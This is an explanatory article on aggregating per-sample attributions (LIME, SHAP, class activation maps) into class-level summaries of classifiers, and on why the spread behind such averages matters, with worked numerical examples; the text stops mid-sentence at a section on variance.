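# Showing the variability behind class-level explanations of classifiers

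## Attributions, class-level summaries and what it means to trust one

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it may label a photograph as a wolf or a husky, or use the bytes of a network packet to identify the application that sent it. Developers train most classifiers on labelled examples. The trained model computes a score for each class and picks the class that scores highest. A deep neural network or an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees computes these scores through so many intermediate numbers that nobody can tell from them why an input received its label.

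Attribution methods offer a partial remedy. An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature of a sample contributed to a model's output. A sample is a single input, and a feature is one component of it, such as a pixel, a word, a byte or the age entry in a table of personal data. A positive attribution means the feature raised the model's score, and a negative one means it lowered it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrated the idea with a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache count for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it, so a doctor can compare these reasons with medical knowledge before acting. Their method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the sample, records the classifier's output for each copy and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

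### From one decision to a whole class

An explanation of this kind is local, meaning it concerns one sample. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trust in a prediction, which a user needs before acting on it, from trust in a model, which a developer needs before deploying it. They argued that a single local explanation cannot justify trust in the model.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out messages correctly. The local explanation of one message put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. That explanation alone could not show whether the classifier treated the whole class this way, but the training data pointed to a wider problem. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy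 was 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects that the researchers collected separately.

Inspecting explanations one at a time can work for small collections, but Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, consider it infeasible for large ones, especially when the pattern of interest occurs in a small fraction of the data. They cite the PASCAL VOC image collection, where about 20% of the training photographs of horses carried a watermark that classifiers can learn to rely on instead of the horse. A reviewer who looked at three or four of the horse photographs could easily miss the watermark.

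Practitioners therefore condense attributions into summaries. For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine-learning developers from fields such as medicine, finance and retail, all of whom used attributions averaged over many samples somewhere in their work. The developers used these averages to get an overall sense of what a model had learned, check that the top features matched their expectations, decide which features to study further and explain the model to other people. Those averages covered the entire training set. A class-level summary does the same for one class, combining the attributions of many of its samples into a single map, table or ranking.

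Cherepanov, Ulmer and colleagues (2022) built class-level summaries for network traffic in *Visualization Of Class Activation Maps To Explain AI Classification*. They averaged the attribution maps of 100 packets for each application and noted which bytes stood out. These were the port numbers in the packet header for YouTube, and a few bytes near the start of the payload, the part of the packet that carries the content, for the file-copying protocol SCP. A network expert can check these findings against the published protocols, which would be hard with 100 separate maps.

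### Class activation maps and SHAP values

The maps in that study were class activation maps (CAMs). A CAM is an attribution map computed from the last convolutional layer of a neural network and the output weights of one class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAMs for images. The method requires a network with a particular arrangement of final layers, and its derivation follows those layers step by step.

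A convolutional layer slides small filters along its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a set of activations with one value per position, which are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Let $f_k(x)$ be the activation of feature map $k$ at position $x$ in the last convolutional layer. For an image, $x$ stands for a pair of coordinates; for a packet, it is the place of a byte in the sequence. The next step, global average pooling, replaces each feature map by its mean over all $N$ positions:

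$$F_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x f_k(x)$$

The output layer then multiplies each mean by a weight $w_k^c$, which the network has learned for feature map $k$ and class $c$, and adds up the products. Because the sums are finite, their order can change without affecting the result:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x)$$

The inner sum gives one number for each position, and those numbers are the CAM:

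$$M_c(x) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x)$$

The score $S_c$ of class $c$ is thus the mean of its map. For example, if two feature maps over three positions are $(0, 4, 2)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, with class weights of 1 and −1, the CAM is $(-1, 4, 1)$. The middle position is evidence for the class and the first is evidence against it. The mean of the CAM is 4/3, the same score the network gets by pooling the feature maps and then weighting the results.

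Published versions differ slightly. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a plain sum, so their map adds up to the score, while *Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) keeps the factor $1/N$, which changes the scale of the score but not the map. Zhou and colleagues also set to zero the bias, a constant that many networks add to each class score. If a network has a bias, that part of the score cannot be attributed to any position.

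For images, the map is usually coarser than the photograph, and a program enlarges it to fit. Cherepanov and colleagues avoided this step in their 2022 study by padding every layer with zeros, so that a packet of 1,500 bytes yields a map of 1,500 values. Each value can still depend on as many as 49 neighbouring bytes, rather than just one, because the network behind their averaged maps has eight convolutional layers, with filters seven bytes wide, between the input and the map.

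SHAP values, the other attribution that recurs in the following sections, work with any model. They divide a prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average prediction and reveal the sample's features one at a time. They credit each feature with the resulting change in the expected prediction and average this credit over all possible orders. A sample's SHAP values add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction.

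For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, its weight times the difference between its value and the mean. If the weight of age is positive, a person older than average gets a positive attribution for age and a person younger than average gets a negative one. Even a linear model therefore gives the same feature attributions of opposite sign in different samples.

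### One row per sample, one column per feature

Suppose an analyst computes attributions for $n$ samples of a class, each with $m$ features, and stacks them into an $n \times m$ matrix $A$, where $a_{ij}$ is the attribution of feature $j$ in sample $i$. Each row is a local explanation, and each column holds all the attributions that one feature received within the class. Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2023) arrange the CAMs of a class this way in *Towards the Visualization of Aggregated Class Activation Maps*.

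A class-level summary reduces each column to one number. The commonest choice for CAMs is the mean,

$$\bar{a}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ij},$$

though Cherepanov and colleagues also offer the median, which extreme values affect less, and the most frequent value, which they estimate from a smoothed histogram. With SHAP values the custom is to drop the signs first and average $|a_{ij}|$. There is a good reason for that: in the linear model above, the signed SHAP values of every feature average to exactly zero over the data that supplied the mean $\bar{x}_j$, so a signed average over the full dataset would make every feature look irrelevant. Over a single class the signed average need not vanish.

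Taking the absolute value of attributions before or after averaging them can change a feature's score. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both orders to decide which parts of a time series to keep. Averaging first lowers the scores of features whose attributions have mixed signs, while taking the absolute value first favours features with large attributions of either sign. For example, a feature with attributions of +2 in half of the samples and −2 in the other half scores 0 if averaging comes first and 2 if the absolute value does.

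The choice of rows matters too. Cherepanov and colleagues group the maps by predicted class in their 2023 paper, so a husky that the model misclassifies as a wolf would count among the wolves. This makes sense for learning what the model treats as a wolf, but a reader who takes "class" to mean the true class will misread the result. The columns also need to mean the same thing in every row, which is true of bytes in a packet header but not of pixels in ordinary photographs.

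### Four questions about trust

The question of whether to trust a class summary is ambiguous, and evidence that is useful for one reading of it can be worthless for another. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *φ-Table* about models that predict a quantity. They argue that a ranking of features by mean absolute SHAP value does not show the direction of a feature's effect, how uncertain that direction is, whether it holds under resampling, or how well a simple summary fits the model. They report each of these separately in a table. For class-level summaries, four questions need separating.

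A class-level summary may not describe most samples in the class. A mean of 1 can come from a column in which every entry is 1, or from one in which a fifth of the entries are 5 and the rest are 0. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) criticise bar charts of average SHAP values because each bar merges how strong an effect is with how common it is. In their model of mortality risk, built from the records of 14,407 people, many medical test values had low importance on average but could be extremely important for specific individuals. Okeson and colleagues found that age ranked highest in a model of income and in a model of mortality, and pointed out that neither ranking shows whether age matters equally for everyone. To find out, an analyst has to look at the spread of a feature's attributions across the samples in a class.

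An average over 100 packets estimates the average that unlimited packets of the same kind would give, and its uncertainty is how far it may be from that value. For random samples, statisticians usually express this uncertainty as the standard error $s_j/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of column $j$ and $n$ is the number of samples. The standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation with 100 samples and a hundredth with 10,000. More samples measure the spread better but don't make it smaller, so an analyst can know an average almost exactly even when hardly any sample lies near it. The standard error also applies only to the kind of sample that was averaged. In 2022, Cherepanov and colleagues chose their 100 packets from those that the model had classified with more than 90% confidence, so adding more packets of that kind would not give an average over packets classified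 with less confidence.

One question is whether the attributions reflect what the model computes. Ribeiro and colleagues require at least local fidelity, meaning that an explanation matches the model's behaviour near the sample. They tested LIME on classifiers restricted to ten features per sample, so they knew which features mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. For most classifiers, those features aren't known. Matching the class score is weak evidence of fidelity, since a CAM averages to that score by construction, and so would countless other ways of dividing it among the positions. Some methods also add noise of their own, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME does so through its random sampling.

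A retrained model may not give the same summary, even if its accuracy and predictions are the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models that agreed in their predictions and found substantially different SHAP rankings in more than a third of the comparisons, mainly between models of different types. This may not matter much to an analyst who wants to know about one deployed model, but it matters a great deal to someone who hopes to learn from the summary which bytes characterise an application in general.

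A display of spread directly shows only whether the summary describes most samples. It shows how the entries within each column differ, and all the entries come from one model and one attribution method. A reader who also knows the number of samples can use the spread to calculate the standard error, which measures the summary's precision. The display gives no direct evidence about whether the attributions are faithful or would stay similar if the model were retrained. For example, an attribution method that ignored the model and returned the same map for every sample would produce a display with no spread.

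## Making attributions from different samples comparable

Averaging attributions over a class requires the samples to be aligned, meaning that each column refers to the same thing in every sample. Header bytes meet this requirement, but pixels in photographs don't. The values also need a common scale, so that an attribution of 2 means the same amount of influence in every sample. Whether the values share a scale depends mostly on the attribution method.

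### Fixed positions and moving objects

Cherepanov and colleagues restrict their 2023 method to what they call semantically structured data, in which every unit of information has a fixed place. Packet headers are an example. After they removed the Ethernet header, bytes 10 to 12 of every packet held the protocol number and the header checksum. Three of the four application classes they compare had high average attributions at these bytes, whose meaning a network expert can look up.

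Alignment gets worse further into the packet. After the IP header comes a transport header, which is 8 bytes long in UDP and at least 20 in TCP. If a class contains both kinds of packet and the shorter header isn't padded, byte 35 is content in a UDP packet but part of the header in a TCP packet. Cherepanov and colleagues also pad short packets to 1,500 bytes, so byte 1,200 is content in some packets and padding in others. Averaging the attributions at either position mixes values for different kinds of data.

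Photographs have this problem at every pixel, since it can show an eye in one picture and grass in the next. Suppose a watermark always gets an attribution of 8 and appears in each of the four corners in a quarter of the photographs, while the animal in the centre always gets 3. The pixel-wise average is then 2 in each corner and 3 in the centre, so the animal appears more important than the watermark, although the watermark had the higher attribution in every photograph. The spread is misleading too, because each corner has an attribution of 8 in a quarter of the photographs and 0 in the rest. This looks like a feature with two roles, but only the watermark's position changed.

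*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) avoids the problem by combining attributions only for features with a well-defined meaning, which excludes the raw inputs of image and speech recognition. Other researchers transform the samples so that their columns match.

### Moving samples onto a common template

Faces all have the same parts in roughly the same arrangement. In *Canonical Saliency Maps*, John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021) cover one small patch of a face at a time, measure how far the classifier's confidence falls, and record the fall at the matching point on a standard frontal face, which they find by fitting a three-dimensional face model to the photograph. Averaging these maps over many photographs gives one map for the whole classifier. Its main pattern was visible after 100 random photographs, and the map hardly changed after 1,000. John and colleagues infer that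 face networks consistently rely on a few features. However, any average settles as photographs are added, even if the individual maps disagree, so measuring their spread would test consistency better.

Heartbeats also follow a template. In an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, each beat contains a tall spike called the R-peak. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2023) cuts out the signal and its attributions from 300 milliseconds before each R-peak to 500 milliseconds after it. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) instead stretches or compresses each cardiac cycle to 500 time steps. A fixed-length window preserves durations, but the later waves of a fast and a slow heart can fall in different columns. Resampling reduces that mismatch but loses the durations, which can matter for diagnosis.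 For example, doctors recognise atrioventricular block, one of the diseases in the study, by an interval longer than 200 milliseconds.

Some misalignment arises before the attribution maps are computed. Integrated gradients, a common attribution method, compares each sample with a reference input. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) use a person's resting ECG as the reference for recordings made during exercise. If the two recordings start at different points of the heartbeat, the method attributes influence to differences that have nothing to do with exercise, and aligning the finished maps would not remove these errors. Getnet et al. therefore shift the reference until it best matches the recording before computing the attributions.

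### Averaging over named segments

Horses in photographs face in different directions and are often partly out of view, so no single template fits them. A segmentation program can instead mark the pixels that belong to the mane, the hooves or a watermark. An analyst can then average the attributions within each segment and compare, for example, the manes in different photographs, wherever they appear.

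Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, did this for a single segment. They wanted to know whether a classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors use to mark biopsy sites. Let $s_i(p)$ be the attribution of pixel $p$ in image $i$, and let $R_{ik}$ be the set of pixels in that image that belong to segment $k$. The mean attribution of the segment is

$$m_{ik} = \frac{1}{|R_{ik}|}\sum_{p \in R_{ik}} s_i(p).$$

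Averaging $m_{ik}$ over the images gives the global saliency of the segment. ("Saliency map" is another name for an attribution map of an image.)

The collection contained 12,563 photographs. Ink appeared in 48% of those of ordinary moles and 76% of those of actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin condition, so a model could use it as a clue to the diagnosis. Pfau and colleagues trained another model on a selection in which 66% of every class had ink. The variance between classes in the attribution of ink fell from 0.007 to 0.003, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.33). They also measured what share of the 2% most salient pixels lay on ink. This measure reflected the bias in the training data with one attribution method but not with another.

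Hinns and Martens object that a global saliency of 15, for example, means little without other segments to compare it with, and that an analyst must already suspect the ink before measuring it. Their Segment Attribution Tables (SATs) apply the same formula to every named segment in an image, producing one table per image with one row per segment.

For attribution methods that produce negative values, the absolute value $|m_{ik}|$ is taken after averaging over a segment's pixels. If half of an ear's pixels have attributions of +3 and the other half −3, they cancel and the ear scores 0, whereas an ear with +1 at every pixel scores 1. Segments whose pixels share a sign can therefore rank above segments with larger attributions of mixed sign. Values cancel only within an image, because the tables already hold absolute values when the analyst averages over images. A segment that counts for the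 class in some images and against it in others can therefore keep a high average, and the combined table doesn't show that its role changed.

A mean per pixel also favours small segments with concentrated attributions. A watermark of 500 pixels with a mean of 0.01 ranks above a body of 20,000 pixels with a mean of 0.002, although the body's total attribution is eight times as large. Hinns and Martens also record each segment's size and total attribution, so an analyst can check for this.

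Finally, they rank the segments within each image, giving rank 1 to the largest mean. Ranks make images comparable even when their attributions have different scales, but they don't show how much the segments' means differ. A segment ranks first whether its mean is 1% larger than the next or ten times as large.

### Segments that appear in only some images

Not every photograph shows hooves or a watermark, so combining the tables requires a rule for missing segments. Relative aggregation averages a segment's attribution over only the images that contain it. Absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts the attribution as zero wherever the segment is missing. (The name does not refer to absolute values.) For ranks, the absolute rule puts a missing segment one place below the last segment found in the image. If segment $k$ occurs in $n_k$ of $n$ images, its absolute mean attribution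 is $n_k/n$ times its relative mean attribution.

Suppose 100 images all contain eyes, a mane and background, with mean attributions of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Ten of them also contain a watermark with a mean attribution of 0.50.

| Segment | Images | Relative mean | Absolute mean | Relative mean rank | Absolute mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Eyes | 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
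| Mane | 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Background | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The watermark comes first under the relative rule and last under the absolute one. Its absolute mean rank is 3.7 because it ranks first in ten images and fourth in the other 90. An analyst looking for rare shortcuts would miss it in the absolute table, which merges strength with frequency. Lundberg and colleagues made the same complaint about bar charts of SHAP values. The relative table is weaker in another way, because its figure for the watermark is based on ten images, and a segment that the program found only once could rank first. Hinns and Martens therefore print the number of images beside each segment's name.

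The rule for missing segments also affects the spread. In this example, the watermark's attributions have a standard deviation of 0 under the relative rule. Under the absolute rule, the 90 added zeros raise it to 0.15, three times the mean.

### Tests on photographs

Hinns and Martens first tried SATs on the image classifier VGG16, using 100 photographs each of Chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras. They asked ChatGPT to suggest twelve characteristic parts for each class and removed those that would be hard to detect. For the Chihuahuas, the parts of the face ranked highest, led by the eyes. The difference between the ears and the head was not statistically significant. Six attribution methods gave similar rankings, but the researchers warn against giving this agreement much weight. Their diagrams used the absolute rule, so any segment that the program often failed to find ranked low under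 all six methods.

The next test used Biased Action Recognition, a collection of photographs that shows each action in a typical setting in the training images, such as climbers on rock walls, and in other settings in the test images. Hinns and Martens trained one network on these training images and a less biased one on a mixture that included some of the test images, with random cropping and flipping. They compared the two networks on climbing, diving and fishing. The person ranked first in only one of the six tables, although all three classes are human actions. In the less biased network, the person mattered more in all three classes, while rock, water and sea generally mattered less. This network still relied heavily on the background, as expected, because many of its training images had the usual settings.

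For a more controlled test, they placed watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. They varied the share of watermarked zebra photographs across training sets and measured accuracy on clean and watermarked versions of the test images.

The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once it appeared in 15% of the zebra training images, but accuracy stayed fairly stable until that share passed 25%. Above 25%, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the gap in accuracy between the two test sets grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. At the largest gap, the network labelled every clean image a horse and every image with a watermark a zebra. The eyes ranked high across the models, even where half of the zebra training images had watermarks. In that case, three-quarters of all the training images were still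 unmarked, so the network could benefit from learning what the animals look like.

This is good evidence that SATs can reveal a shortcut before accuracy does, but the test was easier than a real audit in two ways. The researchers replaced "neck" with "watermark" in the list of segments, so they were measuring a shortcut they already suspected. They also computed the tables on the fully watermarked test set, so the watermark was rare only in training. If only 15% of an auditor's images contained the watermark, the auditor would have fewer examples to work with, and the absolute rule would rank the watermark lower.

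### Shares of attribution in medical scans

The same approach helps when a single explanation is too large to read. A segmentation model for medical scans assigns a label, such as "heart" or "ribs", to every voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. With 17 labels and 512 voxels along each side, explaining one scan takes more than a billion attributions. Chrabaszcz, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models*, reduce them to a 17-by-17 table with a method called Agg²Exp. Each entry gives the share of the attribution for label $a$ that falls in region $b$:

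$$e_{b \to a} = \frac{\sum_{p \in b} |s_a(p)|}{\sum_{p} |s_a(p)|}$$

Here $s_a(p)$ is the attribution of voxel $p$ for label $a$, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole scan. Averaging the tables over many scans gives a summary for the model. Because the formula sums attributions instead of averaging them per voxel, a large region can get a large share even if each of its voxels has little influence. This is the reverse of the bias in SATs.

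Chrabaszcz and colleagues applied the method to 32 public and 127 private chest scans. To label ribs, the model relied mostly on the ribs themselves, whereas for the pulmonary vein it also relied heavily on the heart and lungs. The researchers also found many outliers, in which diseased regions such as fluid around the lungs influenced the labels. They used an anomaly detector to find scans with unusual attribution shares for the lower right lung. The patients whose scans it rated most unusual had severe changes in or near that lung, which suggests that the model handles such patients differently, a pattern that averages alone would not show.

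### Putting samples on one scale

Dividing by the total, as Agg²Exp does, gives every scan the same weight. Whether this is desirable depends on what the original values mean. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define a property called completeness, under which the attributions of a sample add up to the difference between its prediction and the prediction for a reference:

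$$\sum_j a_{ij} = f(x_i) - f(x')$$

Here $x_i$ is the sample, $x'$ the reference and $f$ the model's score. If the reference is the same for every sample, an attribution of 2 always means two units of the score. SHAP values have this property, with the average prediction as the reference, and CAMs without a bias term have a similar one. Plain gradients don't have this property, because they measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Pfau and colleagues accept averaging attributions directly across images if they satisfy completeness, and otherwise call for normalising them, either within each image or across the dataset.

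Completeness does not make attributions from different models comparable, though. Pfau and colleagues compared two models with statistically indistinguishable confidence values and found clearly different distributions of attributions. They concluded that each model needs its own normalisation.

Within one model, normalising each sample separately erases the difference between strong and weak evidence. Suppose a class has three samples, with attributions of (8, 2), (0, 1) and (0, 1) for two features. The averages are 2.67 and 1.33, so the first feature ranks first. Dividing each sample by its own maximum gives (1, 0.25), (0, 1) and (0, 1), with averages of 0.33 and 0.75, so the second feature ranks first. The spread also changes, because the second feature's largest attribution, in the first sample, becomes its smallest.

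Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem when displaying attribution maps of barley grains in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*. If each map's maximum gets the darkest colour, a map with tiny values looks as strong as one with large values. They recommend dividing all maps from one method by the same number, and use the 99th percentile of the whole set so that a few extreme values don't determine the scale. Dividing by a shared number changes the units but preserves the ranking of the averages and the relative size of the spread.

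Subtracting a number from attributions can also change their meaning. Min-max normalisation, one of several methods in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022), subtracts a map's minimum and divides by its range. It turns both (−2, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) into (0, 0.5, 1), although only the first map contains evidence against the class. *NormEnsembleXAI* (2024) warns that centring attributions can reverse their signs. For a CAM without a bias term, the mean of the map is the class score, so subtracting the mean removes the score. Both studies normalise in order to combine different attribution methods, whose units are not comparable. An analyst averaging maps from a single method that satisfies completeness has less reason to normalise.

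Samples may still not count equally after normalisation. Gumpfer and colleagues scale the positive part of each ECG map to run from 0 to 1, then add up the attribution inside a medically important region across all beats and divide it by the total attribution across all beats. Suppose one beat has 10 units of attribution, 9 of them inside the region, and another has 90 units, also with 9 inside. This method gives 18%, because the beat with more attribution counts for more. Averaging the two beats' percentages, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues do with their scans, gives 50%.

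Keeping attributions in their original units is better for finding what moves the class score most, if the method satisfies completeness. Shares are better for describing where the evidence lies in a typical sample. If the two summaries disagree, a few samples with large attributions may dominate the average in original units.

### Spread that comes from the segmentation

Errors in the segments can make samples look different even when the model treats them alike. Suppose an eye covers 100 pixels, each with an attribution of 0.6, and the surrounding fur has an attribution of zero. The mask is the set of pixels that the program assigns to the eye. If it fits exactly, the mean attribution is 0.6. If it also covers 100 pixels of fur, the mean drops to 0.3. Hinns and Martens widened their masks by two pixels because the masks were often too tight and the highest attributions tended to lie at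 the edges of segments.

Missed segments distort the results more under the absolute rule, which records a zero whether the eye is out of view or the program failed to find it. If the program tends to miss eyes in profile, the profile photographs form a cluster at zero and look like a group for which the model ignores eyes. Small segments are especially easy to miss. Wagner and colleagues found that assigning each moment of an ECG to a single segment sometimes lost the short peaks entirely. They instead weight each attribution by the probability that it belongs to the segment, so a peak still contributes even when another label is more probable.

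Segmentation can also change the attributions themselves. LIME gives one value to each segment of an image, and Tětková and colleagues got different explanations of the same grain from the same model when they divided the image differently. Agg²Exp takes its regions from the labels produced by the model being explained, so if the model labels a scan badly, the regions are poorly drawn too.

Moving the borders on purpose shows how much the results depend on them. Gumpfer and colleagues had two cardiologists mark the medically important part of the heartbeat for each of four diseases, and used these regions to compare 13 attribution methods. Shifting the borders by up to 10 of the 500 time steps did not change the broad ranking of the methods. When they extended the regions by 20 steps, several methods that had scored below chance on at least one disease rose above chance on all four, because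 the larger regions included the tall spike of the heartbeat. To check the spread in the same way, an analyst can widen and narrow every mask by a few pixels and recompute the standard deviation of each segment's attributions. This will not detect segments that the program missed entirely, so the images with zeros have to be checked separately.

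## How an average misleads and which measures of spread reveal it

A column's average can be far from most of its attributions, even when the columns are aligned and share a unit. The made-up class below has 100 samples and five features, whose attributions vary in different ways.

| Feature | Attributions | Mean | Median | Mean absolute value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, consistent | 50 at 2.8, 50 at 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
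| B, split | 50 at +6, 50 at −6 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C, rare but strong | 10 at +10, 90 at 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| D, irrelevant | 50 at −0.2, 50 at +0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| E, evenly spaced | 100 values in equal steps from −6 to +10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

The mean describes A well, since every attribution lies within 0.2 of it. B and D both have a mean of 0, although B changes the class score by 6 units in every sample and D hardly changes it. C has a mean of 1, but 90 of its attributions are 0 and the other ten are 10. E has a mean of 2, but only 24 of its attributions lie within 2 units of it. Ranking by mean alone would put A first, then E, then C, with B and D tied for last.

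### Attributions that cancel

Feature B disappears from the summary because its positive and negative attributions cancel. This can happen because the feature has different values in different samples, as in the linear model where age counts for one person and against another. It can also happen because the feature's effect depends on another feature.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) simulates data in which each one-unit increase in a feature $X_2$ lowers the outcome by 6 if another feature, $X_3$, is negative, and raises it by 6 otherwise. The researchers trained an ensemble of 500 decision trees on 1,000 observations and plotted the average prediction against $X_2$, which gave an almost flat line. When they drew a separate curve for each of 200 observations, some curves rose and others fell. *RHALE* (2023) uses the term heterogeneity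 for this divergence between individual effects and the average effect.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree in models of real data. In Lundberg and colleagues' mortality data, many people had a systolic blood pressure of 180, but the attribution for that reading varied from person to person. The model's predicted risk of death rose more when high blood pressure began early in life.

Cancellation matters most when analysts discard features because their average is close to zero. Papry, Spinnato and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks*, studied networks that predict whether a radio link will fail the next day. They computed SHAP values for the failures that a network had predicted correctly, added up each feature's values over the preceding days and averaged the totals over these failures. They kept the signs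 throughout because they were looking only at correct predictions of failure. In one of the networks, weather measurements averaged close to zero, so the researchers removed these features.

The attributions for a correctly predicted failure should favour failure overall, but a single feature can count for failure on some links and against it on others. A signed average can't distinguish such a feature from an irrelevant one. Papry and colleagues plotted the individual attributions of temperature and precipitation and saw no clear pattern. They also trained a network without the weather data. It had fewer than half as many parameters, and its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected, was 4% higher for rural links and 20% higher for urban ones. This is much better evidence that the weather data were unnecessary than an average near zero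 would be. It doesn't show that the original network ignored them, because a retrained network can do without a feature that the original used.

The SHAP value for a single sample is itself an average over the orders in which features can be revealed, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that positive and negative contributions can cancel in this average too. Suppose a model has two features, and its expected score is 0 with both unknown, 2 with only one known and 0 with both known. Each feature then adds 2 if it comes first and subtracts 2 if it comes second, so both get a SHAP value of 0. If this happened in every sample, both features' SHAP values would have a mean of 0 and no spread, and none of the measures described below would detect the cancellation.

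### Attributions that are rare but strong

C resembles many of the medical test values in the mortality model. Their strong effects were rare and always increased the predicted risk. Lundberg and colleagues take this to mean that there are many ways to die early, which show up as abnormal medical measurements, but few ways to live unusually long. The mean of such a column is too high for most people and far too low for the few the feature affects.

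A high average is therefore a poor guide to what matters in a particular sample. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests this on features inside a language model. The study switches off a feature in one sentence, measures the change in the model's output and checks whether the feature's average attribution or its attribution in that sentence predicts the change better. Features with high averages were often inactive in the sentence, so switching them off changed nothing. According to the study, this partly explains why the averages predicted worse, and the result doesn't prove that single-sentence attributions rank the active features better.

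### What other measures of the centre rescue and lose

The median is the middle value once the attributions are in order, or the midpoint of the two middle values if there is an even number of them. Its main advantage is that a few extreme values barely affect it. OpenStax's *Measures of the center of the data* gives the example of a town where 49 people earn $30,000 a year and one earns $5,000,000. The mean income is $129,400, more than four times what all but one of them earn, while the median is $30,000. NIST, the US standards institute, shows the same effect with 10,000 random numbers drawn from a distribution with very long tails. Their mean was 3.70, well above the vast majority of the values, while their median was −0.016.

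The median of C is 0, which is the exact value for 90 samples but does not reflect the other ten. It improves on the average for an analyst who wants to describe a typical packet, but not for one looking for a watermark that a model uses as a shortcut, who needs to find those ten samples.

For B, the median is no better than the mean. The two middle values are −6 and +6, so the median is 0, a value that no sample has. The median is also unstable, because adding one more sample at +6 moves it from 0 to 6, while the mean moves only to 0.06.

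For columns with more than one peak, Cherepanov and colleagues suggest a third measure, the value at which the density of attributions is highest. Kernel density estimation finds this value by placing a small bump at each attribution and adding the bumps into a smooth curve. OpenStax uses "mode" only for the most frequent value, so data are bimodal if two values tie as most frequent. On a density curve, however, every peak is a mode, and the highest is the global mode.

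If 51 samples of B had an attribution of +6 and 49 had −6, the global mode would be close to +6. Unlike the mean, this value describes about half the class, but it doesn't show that the other half has the opposite attribution. With 50 samples on each side, the two peaks are equally high and the choice between them is arbitrary. For C, the global mode is about 0, so it again fails to reflect the strong attributions. E has no distinct peak, and the position of its highest point is not very informative about the feature.

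The result also depends on how wide the bumps are. For bell-shaped bumps, the two peaks of B merge once each bump's standard deviation reaches 6, half the distance between the peaks. The merged peak is at 0, where there are no samples. A common rule for choosing the standard deviation gives about 2.4 for these data, which keeps the peaks apart.

The mean absolute value moves B from last place to first, with a score of 6, and separates it from D, which scores 0.2. But it loses the direction of the attributions. A feature with an attribution of +6 in every sample would get the same score as B, even though that feature always counts for the class and B counts against the class half the time. Kim and colleagues prove that one feature can have a larger mean absolute SHAP value than another even though a straight line fitted to the model's output gives the first feature a slope of zero. In their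 example, the output is a multiple of $X_1^2$ plus a multiple of $X_2$, with $X_1$ distributed symmetrically around zero. High and low values of $X_1$ have the same effect, so the feature matters but has no overall direction.

Comparing the mean with the mean absolute value shows whether positive and negative attributions have cancelled. If the two are equal apart from the sign, as they are for A and C, nothing has cancelled. For B the mean absolute value is 6 and the mean is 0, so everything has cancelled. The comparison doesn't reveal the problem with C, whose mean and mean absolute value are both 1.

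SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, a documentation page for the software that computes SHAP values, addresses features like C. The default order, by mean absolute value, emphasises broad average effects over rare strong ones, so the page suggests sorting by the largest absolute value instead. This moves C from fourth place to joint first with E. However, the order then depends on one sample per feature, so a single error or unusual input can put a feature at the top.

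No single measure of the centre works for all five features. The mean, the median and the mode each hide all or part of B, and the mean absolute value can't show that B's attributions differ between samples. The analyst therefore needs a second number to show how far the attributions are from the chosen centre. Cherepanov and colleagues, for example, show the centre as the colour of a square and the spread as its size.

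### Measures of spread in the original units

The variance of feature $j$ is the average squared distance between its attributions and their mean,

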